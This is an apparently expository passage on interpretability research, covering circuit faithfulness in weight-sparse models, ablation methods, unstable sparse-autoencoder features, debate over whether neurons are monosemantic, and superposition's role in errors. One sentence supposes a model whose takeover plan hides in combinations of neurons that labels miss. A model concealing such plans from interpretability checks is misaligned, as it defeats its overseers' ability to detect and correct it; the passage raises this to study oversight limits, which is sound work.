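Suppose a model has to continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" rather than "she", and only three of its nodes depend on the name. Node N raises the right pronoun's lead over the wrong one by 2, node P raises it by 3, and node Q lowers it by 3. These effects are the same for every name. Switching a node off sets its contribution to zero.

| Nodes left on | Lead of the right pronoun |
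|---|---|
| N, P and Q (the full model) | 2 |
| P | 3 |
| N and Q | −1 |

A search for a very small circuit with a low loss would keep only P, since no other single node gives as large a lead. P looks sufficient because the model picks the right pronoun with only P on, and necessary because it picks the wrong one with only P off. But Q cancels P on every prompt, so the full model's lead equals N's contribution. An explanation based on P alone would leave out N and the cancellation.

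A real model has far more nodes and therefore far more combinations to choose from. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori cites earlier work in which similar masks performed well on vision tasks even when the network had random weights. One reader replied that searching enough random pieces of metal will eventually turn up a usable screw, but that doesn't mean a screw's shape tells us nothing about its purpose. The reader was referring to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which says that random networks contain small subnetworks that learn well. Drori answered that those subnetworks still need training, while the subnetworks selected by the masks worked without it.

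### The February 2026 replication

Drori did the replication in the Anthropic Fellows Program and published it in February 2026. The two-layer models were trained on 2 billion tokens of simple stories. One was dense, and the other three had between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 of their weights nonzero. Drori then pruned them on three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" in a sentence with two names, and ending a sentence with a full stop or a question mark.

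The main result mostly held up. On both pronoun tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same loss. On the punctuation task, only two did, and by a smaller margin. The comparison is approximate because the models had different numbers of nonzero weights, from 0.5 to 1.4 million.

Drori then ran the pruning method on a nonsense task. The correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, or more than 95% accuracy. The sensible version needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needed more nodes, but the full model had no reason to learn that task, so the search must have built a solution from parts that normally do other things.

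Circuits for the sensible tasks also differed from the original model. In the full model, one attention head attends from the last token to the name. In the circuit for "he" and "she", the same head spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens. The circuit still works because the nodes that supply the head's values are strongly active on names and almost inactive elsewhere. It therefore leaves out the step in which the full model locates the name.

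Some nodes represented different things after pruning. In one pruned model, a node recorded the gender of the first name in the sentence and used it to lower the score of "him". In the original model, that node's value at the last token did not depend on the first name. Another node distinguished questions from statements after pruning but not before.

The clearest evidence comes from the task with two names. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first name. Drori pruned only on sentences whose two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could get the right answer by using either the first name's gender or the opposite of the second name's gender. The two rules disagree when both names have the same gender, as in "when leo went to the shop, jose urged him", where the opposite-gender rule wrongly gives "her".

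The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 89% on opposite-gender sentences and 81% on same-gender ones. Drori ran the pruning with 100 different random seeds and kept the 77 runs that reached the target loss. Many of these runs had produced circuits that used the opposite-gender rule, since they gave the correct pronoun almost no probability on same-gender sentences. The second name may have some influence in the full model too, but a model that relied on it alone would get nearly all the same-gender sentences wrong. Pruning on both kinds of sentence would presumably have excluded the bad rule, but only because Drori already knew about that alternative.

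These results concern the pruning method, and Drori says they are weak evidence about whether weight-sparse training is promising. Drori also used zero ablation, which sets nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues used mean ablation. Drori switched because zero ablation usually gave smaller circuits, but later thought mean ablation might have been more faithful. With mean ablation, the simple "he" or "she" task would have needed about 100 nodes. A commenter on the post was surprised that zero ablation gave smaller circuits, having generally found the opposite.

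### The evidence for the original circuits

Gao and colleagues showed that freezing only the circuit's nodes severely damages the model, but P would pass this test too. A node can be important to the full model without doing the same thing there as in the pruned model. Some of their other tests are more informative because they do not depend on the pruned model.

Researchers described one attention query in the string-closing circuit as constant. To test this, they fixed the query at a single value across all the pretraining text. This raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they removed the query entirely. The constant therefore accounts for about 82% of the query's effect on loss, which supports the description but shows that it is incomplete.

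Correct predictions on new inputs are stronger evidence that the model uses a circuit. The bracket-counting circuit averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, so unmatched brackets in an earlier comment should make the model treat a flat list as a nested one. Gao and colleagues added such a comment, and the model made this mistake. A circuit that only happened to work on the pruning prompts would be unlikely to predict the mistake.

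Even so, they acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect measure of faithfulness and that full confidence would require a stricter test. Drori's results make such a test more necessary, although they come from different models and a different kind of ablation.

### Choosing what to put in a node's place

Switching off a node means replacing its activation with another value, and the choice of replacement affects the result. Suppose a node has the value 4 after a male name and 6 after a female name. On a sentence about Leo, zero ablation replaces the 4 with 0, while mean ablation replaces it with 5. Resample ablation, as *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) defines it, uses the value from a different input, such as the 6 from a sentence about Mia. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes using the constant that minimizes the ablated model's expected loss.

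| Ablation | Replacement | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Also removes the node's usual background level, which later layers may expect |
| Mean | The node's average value | The average may be a value that never occurs |
| Resample | The node's value on another input | Brings in information from that input, and misses a node that has the same value on both |
| Optimal | The constant with the lowest loss | The constant may itself help the circuit do the task |

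*Optimal ablation for interpretability* finds that its method produces smaller circuits with lower loss than earlier methods do. This is useful for measuring how much performance depends on a component, but a small circuit with low loss may still be unfaithful to the model. Drori got similar results by switching to zero ablation, but came to doubt that the change was an improvement.

Researchers must also decide whether to ablate nodes or the connections between them. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* identifies six ways such experiments often differ and finds that faithfulness scores are very sensitive to them. One example is a well-known circuit for working out which of two people receives something. Its discoverers reported that it explains 87% of the model's preference for the right name. But they had ablated only the attention heads outside the circuit, so the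 heads inside it could still affect one another through connections that the circuit diagram leaves out. Gao and colleagues also prune nodes, though they say pruning connections directly would be ideal.

### Stricter tests of a circuit

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests the whole explanation of a circuit instead of just its performance. As Gao and colleagues describe it, if an explanation treats two values of a node as equivalent, swapping them should not affect performance, and if it treats a node as irrelevant, giving that node any value it had on the training text should not affect performance either. For the string-closing circuit, this means one could replace the quote-type signal from one double-quoted string with the signal from another, while every node outside the circuit took its value from unrelated text.

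Gao and colleagues' circuits do not fully pass. The researchers tested interchangeability in a simplified way by forcing every node in a circuit to one of two values. This often worked, but the results were noisy, and some nodes need more than two values. For example, one node in the bracket-counting circuit has different values outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. Using random values for irrelevant nodes was also much harder than using their averages.

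They argue that mean ablation, the weaker test, is still reasonable because unusual activations should hurt a circuit much more often than they help it, so the test is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. This is plausible for a circuit chosen in advance, but a pruning search selects the combinations that score best, so it may find the rare cases in which unusual activations help. Drori considers causal scrubbing an improvement but possibly too strict.

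Normalization gives pruned circuits another unfair advantage. Before a transformer scores the possible next tokens, it divides the residual stream by its overall size. Suppose the full model's stream has size 10, with 2 units pointing towards the right pronoun. Normalization reduces those 2 units to 0.2. If a pruned circuit supplies only 0.5 units in that direction, but pruning has also shrunk the whole stream to size 1, normalization leaves the 0.5 unchanged. The circuit then favors the right pronoun more strongly than the full model does, even though it supplied only a quarter as much in that direction before normalization.

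To prevent this, Drori froze the normalization factors at their values from the full model, so the circuit in this example would get 0.05 instead of 0.5. The circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss. On the task with two names, freezing made circuits from a wider model generalize better to same-gender sentences, but circuits from a narrower model generalize worse. Drori thinks freezing is right in principle but does not fully solve the problem. The 100 runs for each model shared one set of pruning settings, so the choice of settings could explain part of the difference.

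A commenter on Drori's post who works on parameter decomposition suggests using an adversarial search to find which nodes outside the circuit raise the loss most when switched off, instead of switching them all off at once. In the example with three nodes, circuit P fails this test because leaving Q on and switching N off reduces the lead to zero. N alone also fails, because leaving Q on and switching P off gives a lead of −1. The smallest circuit that passes is N and P together, with a lead of 2 if Q stays on and 5 if Q is switched off. The test therefore brings back N, but it can still leave out Q and the cancellation. A search for the largest change in the lead, in either direction, would also reveal that Q is missing.

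Random ablation is a milder version. If N and Q are each on half the time, circuit P loses its lead in only one of the four equally likely combinations. In a large model, the damaging combinations may be too rare for random draws to find. An adversary can find them, but if it could choose different nodes for every input, it might break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise. The commenter therefore requires it to use one set of nodes for a whole batch of inputs.

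Bushnaq and colleagues report that adversarial ablation seemed important for identifying which pieces of their decomposed model affected its output. They say this casts some doubt on most other methods of finding subnetworks. They have an interest in this conclusion, since the adversary is the main new part of their method. A longer adversarial search could also still break their decomposition. But their argument fits Drori's results, which show how easily a search for a subnetwork can succeed without an adversary.

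Drori also suggests testing whether attribution graphs predict a model's behaviour on unseen prompts, and expects them to be more faithful than the pruned circuits because the procedure that simplifies them does not directly minimize the loss. For weight-sparse models, the next step would be to choose a good measure of faithfulness, change the pruning method to satisfy it, and see whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. The 16-fold size difference that Gao and colleagues found could shrink or grow under such a method.

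### Different starting points, different features

Sparse autoencoders raise a related problem, because their features may depend on their random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with about 32,000 features on the same MLP of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both were trained on the same data in the same order, and differed only in their starting weights.

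Paulo and Belrose paired the features of two autoencoders to maximize their average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each pairing. By this standard, the autoencoders shared only 42% of their features. The share was 30% for autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on the larger Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each one appeared in none of the others.

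Features that appear in only one autoencoder can still be easy to interpret. One such feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 when a language model used it to predict where the feature would be active. The feature matched with it in the other autoencoder responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. A convincing description is therefore little evidence that another training run would find the same feature.

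Overlap fell with larger dictionaries and more active features, and rose with longer training. Autoencoders with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty were more consistent than those with TopK, which may explain why *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training was robust across two seeds. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier work on GPT-2 found more than 90% of features in common, but with smaller dictionaries and ReLU autoencoders.

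Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report a more optimistic result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, each with about 16,000 features. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other runs. This figure is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's figures, because the two studies used different models and dictionaries, and this one matched features by their decoder directions alone.

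Most features were either stable, reappearing in nearly every run, or part of a smaller unstable group that reappeared in almost none. Unstable features were active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and responded more to surface details. About 39% of their descriptions mentioned a substring, compared with 11% for stable features. They also had less influence on the model. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and next-token predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen to account for their lower frequency.

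Unstable features may also come from a part of the activation space that the autoencoders find every time but divide up differently. For example, one run might describe a four-dimensional space with features along its four axes, while another uses (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1, −1), (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1). Each feature in one set has a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5 with every feature in the other, so none of them match, even though both sets cover the same space. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the space covered by unstable features in one run closely approximated the space covered by those in other runs. We should therefore be more confident that the model uses a certain part of its activation space than that it uses one particular unstable feature.

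New autoencoders built from the features that reappeared most often reconstructed the activations almost as well as ordinary ones after brief further training, so consistent features need not make reconstruction much less accurate. The further training made some features less stable again, which suggests that the less stable directions help with reconstruction and are not just noise.

### Features that split or absorb one another

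The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. Paulo and Belrose describe earlier work on feature splitting, in which a larger autoencoder replaced one feature with several more specific ones. A small dictionary might have one feature for punctuation, while a larger one has separate features for commas, full stops and brackets. Researchers have also broken features down further by training autoencoders on the feature directions of other autoencoders. There may be no size at which the features stop dividing, so the number of nodes in a circuit partly depends on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

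Feature absorption causes a different problem by giving a general feature exceptions that the feature's label does not mention. A feature for words starting with L may stay inactive on "lion" if the "lion" feature already includes that information. If researchers ablate the general feature, the model may still be able to use the first letter of "lion". They could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't need this information, when they had removed it from every word except "lion".

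Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main reason different seeds produce different features. They found no evidence of it in their own autoencoders, but the available test was designed for the residual stream and may not detect absorption in MLPs. Parameter decomposition may avoid splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues say their method does not seem to split its pieces further when given more of them, and they attribute what looked like splitting in their earlier work to a mathematical error.

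### Scores from random features

If an autoencoder has found the features a model uses, it should do much better than one whose features are partly random. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B by training autoencoders with some parts frozen at their random starting values. They froze the feature directions in one version. In another, they froze the encoder, so training could change a feature's threshold but not what the feature responded to.

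The table gives results for Gemma. The reconstruction scores come from an autoencoder with learned thresholds, called JumpReLU, and the others from BatchTopK.

| Test | Fully trained | Random directions | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Identifying a concept from one feature | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing one attribute and leaving others alone | 0.72–0.74 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

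Random directions identified concepts such as a text's language or topic as well as trained ones did. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. The fully random versions did clearly worse on reconstruction and editing, so those tests still detect some learning.

The closer results that Korznikov and colleagues emphasize come from the nearly random autoencoders mentioned earlier, in which each direction could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value. These autoencoders explained 0.79 of the variation. They could still learn a good deal about the model, because a direction within this limit can have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to its starting value, while two random directions in Gemma's residual stream typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Their high scores therefore do not show that random features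 are nearly as good as learned ones.

Good scores can come from directions that are far from the true ones. On artificial data whose known features occurred with unequal frequency, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all among the most common. Even a model that has learned nothing can seem interpretable. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues in which autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights produced features with plausible descriptions.

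Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not of sparse autoencoders in general. They suggest that new types of autoencoder should have to beat the partly random versions by a wide margin. The same check would work for transcoders, which supply the features in attribution graphs, but Korznikov and colleagues have not yet tried it.

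## Whether overlapping features cause reasoning errors

The case for sparse and orthogonal representations assumes that features overlap in ordinary models and that this overlap causes errors. A researcher who had helped establish the first assumption rejected it in an October 2026 essay. Some evidence supports the second, but most of it comes from toy networks and image models.

### One job with offshoots

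In a 2020 paper on image models, Nick Cammarata and his co-authors presented one neuron, active on both cat faces and the fronts of cars, as responding to unrelated things. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and much of the field misread such neurons. He thinks this one detects V shapes. According to the Hindustan Times, it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

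Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixing of features in neurons to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns one pattern and then learns related ones. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Superposition would instead put unrelated features in the same neuron because they rarely occur together.

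These explanations make different predictions about a network with too few neurons. If superposition is the cause, a smaller network should combine more unrelated things in each neuron. Cammarata trained an updated version of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that the smaller networks instead had coarser neurons. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one had several for particular kinds of car. He attributes the original network's uninterpretable last layer to its architecture. After he modernized the design without changing the network's size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

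*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) provides evidence against Cammarata's account. It used sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers and found features that are not apparent in single neurons, including curve detectors that filled gaps in the known set. But autoencoders can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition, so this result does not refute the account.

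### What the 90% figure counts

Cammarata's estimate for language models counts poles, the positive and negative ends of a neuron's range, instead of whole neurons. In many recent models, a neuron's value is the product of two numbers. One acts as a gate and is mostly positive or close to zero, while the other can have either sign. If the gate is 2 and the other number is 3, the neuron adds 6 times its output direction to the residual stream. If the other number is −3, it adds −6 times that direction, which has the opposite effect on later layers. A neuron with one job at each end therefore counts as two clean poles, even if the jobs are unrelated.

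From preliminary audits of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. The audits test whether the contexts that activate a pole belong together, so the results depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on how broad a job may be. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

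The tools can also be wrong about what a neuron does. One assigned the Titanic neuron several unrelated jobs because it used only the preceding text, when the neuron was often predicting the next word, "boat". Cammarata calls the percentage a rough indication. When he examined small samples more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, which is an easier standard to meet than having one main job.

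The essay contrasts these figures with 1.7%, from a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, in which GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 307,200 neurons. GPT-4 then used the description to predict how active the neuron would be on each token. The predictions were good enough for 1.7% of the neurons by the project's most generous measure. The new audit covers a different model, counts poles instead of neurons, and tests whether a pole has one main job, not whether a description predicts its activity. The blogger thezvi, who thinks the essay is good work that some readers have oversold, warns against reading the difference as a like-for-like improvement.

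Cammarata's return to GPT-2 XL with newer AI tools allows a closer comparison. According to the Hindustan Times, he now estimates that about 70% of its neurons have one main meaning, based on a random sample of 500. The sampling error is only about 4 percentage points and the model hasn't changed, so most of the rise from 1.7% must come from better tools, a more lenient standard, or both. The remaining gap between 70% and 90% could mean that newer models are cleaner, but the switch from neurons to poles could also explain part of it.

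### Whether the descriptions predict anything

The newsletter Hyperdimensional describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, then explains that Italy produces all of them. The example is meant to show how a seemingly random neuron can make sense, but it also shows how easy it is to find a theme in almost any list after the fact. A description of a neuron therefore needs to predict what the neuron does on new text.

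Goodfire's companion paper tests this. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They had AI agents run experiments on individual neurons and write short descriptions of them. A second model then used each description in three ways:

- It predicted whether the neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
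- It predicted the neuron's activity token by token where the neuron was highly active. Putting these predictions in place of the real values repaired 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, measured against the most that the procedure could repair.
- It wrote new text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The third result is hard to explain if the descriptions were simply made up after the fact. The first is a less demanding test, because text that activates a neuron is easier to tell apart from random text than from similar text that doesn't activate it.

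Tigges and colleagues also grouped each neuron's activations into what they call modes, based on which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. But they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, so their conclusion is milder than the essay's title.

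They found that the model relies mostly on its strong activations. Within each layer and at each token, they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts and set the others to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), an online reply from late November, questions how far this result extends, because the test left untouched the one expert that processes every token. Counting that expert, the model kept about 18% of the neurons in its active experts, rather than 7.8%.

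inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 open models needed in order to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number of neurons needed per token nevertheless rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, because the largest model has about 36 times as many neurons. The number also rose with size in the three other dense families, between 1.4-fold and 6.1-fold. So even if individual neurons get easier to read as models grow, someone explaining a single prediction has to read more of them. The reply did not test the 90% figure itself, which its author plans to do next.

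Another approach is to examine what a neuron adds to the residual stream rather than what activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the token "John" on two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. What a neuron adds is more relevant to whether overlap harms reasoning than how many different inputs activate it, because later layers receive only what the neuron writes.

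### The objection from incomplete explanations

IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* quotes Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, as saying that the essay does not significantly change the big picture. He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

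His other objection would apply even if every label were right. He worries that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. In the Hindustan Times's example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks, and researchers could not detect the plan from either label. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons and therefore nearly a trillion pairs, so nobody could rule out such combinations by checking each one.

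Someone can ignore rare modes and weak activations when working out roughly how a model does arithmetic, but not when trying to guarantee that it never does something dangerous, because dangerous behaviour may be rare and a 2.9% rise in average loss would not reveal it.

### Readable neurons can still write overlapping features

If Cammarata is right about nearly every neuron, that would remove much of the evidence for superposition, because researchers inferred it largely from neurons that seemed to mix unrelated things. Features could still have non-orthogonal directions, though, since polysemantic neurons and superposition are different things, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains.

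The 1.3 million neurons of the largest Gemma 3 model all write to a residual stream with 5,376 entries, so at most 5,376 of their output directions can be at right angles to one another. Two neurons can therefore interfere when a later layer reads their outputs, even if each neuron's function is easy to describe.

Some of this overlap may be harmless repetition. Shone and Dunlap find that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so many neurons could be adding to the same feature along similar directions, and the number of neurons is not the number of features. But a model that stores information about tens of thousands of people, places and words probably has more than 5,376 features, and if so, some distinct features must overlap. Cammarata's essay doesn't refute this narrower form of the first premise, but it makes the idea that models mix concepts arbitrarily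 look much weaker.

### Adversarial examples

The most direct evidence that overlap does harm comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a model give the wrong answer. Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition may be the main cause of these examples. If features overlap, an attacker can shift the readout of one feature by slightly changing many others.

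The mathematics is simple for a readout that takes a dot product with the direction of feature *j*. Suppose the attacker can change the strengths of all the features, as long as the squares of the changes add up to no more than *ε*². The largest possible shift in the readout is

*ε* × √(1 + Σ ⟨*f*ⱼ, *f*ₖ⟩²), summed over all *k* ≠ *j*

When the features are orthogonal, the sum is zero and the shift is at most *ε*. In a dictionary the size of those for Gemma 2 2B, by the Welch bound, the sum is at least 27 for a typical feature, so the shift can be more than 5*ε*. With *ε* = 0.2, the attacker could move the readout by more than 1, enough to make an absent feature look fully present, without changing any feature's strength by more than about 0.04. This calculation applies only to a linear readout that the changes reach before a threshold filters them out.

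In toy models, Gorton and Lewis found that changing the amount of superposition changed the models' resistance to adversarial attack, and that training on adversarial examples reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real but fairly small image classifier, they tested only whether adversarial training reduced superposition, and found that it did.

This is good evidence of cause and effect in the toy models. The ResNet18 result is weaker because adversarial training changes many things about a network, and lower superposition could be a side effect of greater robustness rather than its cause. An attacker searches for the combination of small changes that does the most damage. An ordinary word problem isn't chosen to maximize interference, and the contributions from different features will often cancel, so a model could be easy to attack through its overlapping features and still do arithmetic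 reliably.

### Fractured and entangled representations

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader claim about harm, proposing that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if the model stores one idea in several disconnected pieces, and entangled if things that should be independent affect one another.

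Kumar and colleagues' evidence comes from very small networks that each draw a single picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and returning its colour. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and the software produced random variations on them. Over many rounds of selection, visitors arrived at recognizable images such as a skull. The researchers then used gradient descent, the standard training method, to train other networks to reproduce the same pictures.

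The two kinds of network produced almost the same image but computed it differently. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder skull network could open the mouth or alter an eye while leaving the rest of the face intact, whereas changing one in the conventionally trained network usually distorted several parts of the picture at once. Kumar and colleagues suggest that large models with similar flaws would generalize poorly, be less creative and have trouble learning new things.

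The comparison is striking but is weak evidence about the effect of overlap. The two training methods differ in almost everything, including the goal, the number of intermediate pictures and the involvement of people, so the experiment cannot show which difference produced the cleaner network. It also measures what happens when someone changes the weights, not how often the network makes mistakes. Both networks drew the intended picture. Extending the result to language models is a hypothesis.

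Fracture is also a different problem from superposition. Suppose a model has learned one subtraction rule for "gives away" and a separate one for "loses". Even if the rules use orthogonal features and never interfere, the model could still fail on "misplaces", because neither rule covers it and the model never learned what the two rules have in common.

### Recovering overlapping features exactly

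One argument against harm is that features can overlap without being confused with each other. Compressed sensing, a field of mathematics, studies how to recover a long list of numbers from a much shorter list of measurements when most of the original numbers are zero. The problem is the same when a layer has to work out which of the many features stored in a small residual stream are active.

One recovery method finds the feature with the largest readout, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the process on what remains. For example, a four-dimensional stream could have eight features. A1 to A4 lie along the four axes, and the other four are M1 = (½, ½, ½, ½), M2 = (½, ½, −½, −½), M3 = (½, −½, ½, −½) and M4 = (½, −½, −½, ½). Each A direction has a dot product of ½ or −½ with each M direction, so the two sets overlap heavily. If A1 is active with strength 3 and M1 with strength 1, the stream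 is (3.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

| | A1 | A2, A3, A4 | M1 | M2, M3, M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True strength | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| First readout | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Readout after subtracting 3.5 × A1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |

Three inactive features have initial readouts of 1.5, which is more than the true strength of M1. But A1 has the largest readout, and once the method subtracts A1's contribution, M1 has the largest remaining readout. Fitting the strengths of A1 and M1 together then gives exactly 3 and 1.

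Recovery has to fail for some combinations of the same eight features. A1 and A2 at equal strength add up to (1, 1, 0, 0), and so do M1 and M2, so no decoder can tell the two pairs apart without other information. Overlap would then cause errors, but only when the model needs to distinguish combinations like these.

These results concern what an ideal decoder can do. A transformer layer does not repeat a subtraction until no error remains, although later layers could in principle correct some of the errors that earlier ones leave. Nobody has shown that language models recover their features this way, so overlap does not have to cause errors, but it may still cause some in these models.

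### Computing with overlapping features

Storing features is only useful if the model can also compute with them. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proves that a network can do this efficiently even when the features overlap. One task is to determine, for every pair out of *m* features, whether both are active. With 1,000 features, a network with a separate neuron for each pair would need 499,500 neurons. The paper's construction needs a number that grows roughly as *m*^⅔, as long as only a few features are active at once.

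Each neuron in the construction reads a random selection of features, adds up their strengths, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. If a neuron reads features 1, 2 and 7, its value is 1 when features 1 and 2 are active and 0 when only one of the three is. Its value is also 1 when features 1 and 7 are active, so it is polysemantic by design. But suppose 20 neurons read both 1 and 2, and only one of these also reads 7. The average over the 20 is 1 when features 1 and 2 are active, but only 1/20, or 0.05, when 1 and 7 are active, which a later threshold can remove.

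Small errors like this 0.05 could build up over many layers, which would harm multi-step reasoning first. Hänni and colleagues therefore add layers that only correct errors. With these, a network of width *d* can imitate a many-layered network whose width is close to *d*^1.5. Adler and Shavit (2024) prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that, for a broad class of tasks, the number of parameters has to grow slightly faster than the number of features the network computes, however the features share neurons.

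Both papers prove what networks with suitable weights can and cannot do. These results weaken the argument that reliable multi-step computation requires separate features, but they don't show that training finds such weights or that real models include anything like the layers that remove errors.

### Overlap as the price of capacity

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) connect overlap between features with larger models' better text prediction. Starting from the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, they varied the amount of superposition by adjusting weight decay, which usually keeps weights small during training. With weak superposition, the network represented only the most common features, and its loss depended on how common the missing ones were. With strong superposition, it represented every feature, and the loss came from interference and fell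 roughly in proportion to 1/*d*, where *d* is the number of dimensions.

The Welch bound gives the same relationship. When there are many more features than dimensions, the smallest possible average squared overlap is close to 1/*d*, so doubling the width of the stream roughly halves this minimum. Liu and colleagues examined several families of open language models and found that they appear to be in the strong regime, with loss that also falls roughly as 1/*d*. This evidence is observational, and wider models usually also have more layers and more training, so width may not be the only reason their loss falls.

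If the result is right, interference accounts for a good deal of the error in real models' predictions. But a model of the same width could reduce interference only by leaving features out, and a model with no feature for "gives away" will do worse than one whose feature is slightly noisy. Reducing interference without losing features requires a wider model, and developers already make models wider for other reasons.

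### Several search paths in one vector

Reasoning models usually write out their intermediate steps as text, which commits them to one token at a time. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduces Coconut, a method that instead feeds the vector from the model's last layer back in as the next input. This lets the model carry several possibilities forward without choosing between them.

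On ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that require searching a network of made-up categories, GPT-2 trained with Coconut answered 97.0% correctly, compared with 77.5% when it was trained to write its steps. On the GSM8K maths problems, Coconut did worse, scoring 34.1% compared with 42.9%. The method seems to help when a problem requires searching among many branches, but not when it requires a single chain of arithmetic.

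In *Reasoning by Superposition*, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) prove that a two-layer transformer can use continuous thoughts to find out whether one point in a network of one-way links is reachable from another. Suppose A leads to B and C, B leads to D, and C leads to E. After one step, the thought vector is an equal mixture of A, B and C. After two, it is a mixture of all five points. The model then compares the vector with the possible destinations and picks the strongest match. The number of steps equals the length of the longest of the shortest paths between points, while the best known method for a fixed-depth transformer that writes out its steps needs a number that grows with the square of the number of points. The researchers also trained a small two-layer transformer on such puzzles, and it learned to search in parallel without being explicitly taught to.

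In the proof, however, "superposition" means only that several points are present in the vector at once. Their directions are orthogonal, and orthogonality is most useful in this situation. With five points active and the vector scaled to length 1, the vector's dot product with each point's direction is 0.45. If an unreachable point's direction had an overlap of 0.3 with all five, its dot product would be 0.67, and it would look more reachable than the five reachable points. The work therefore shows the value of holding several features in one vector, but it gives no reason to want their directions to overlap.

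### Strong reasoning from ordinary models

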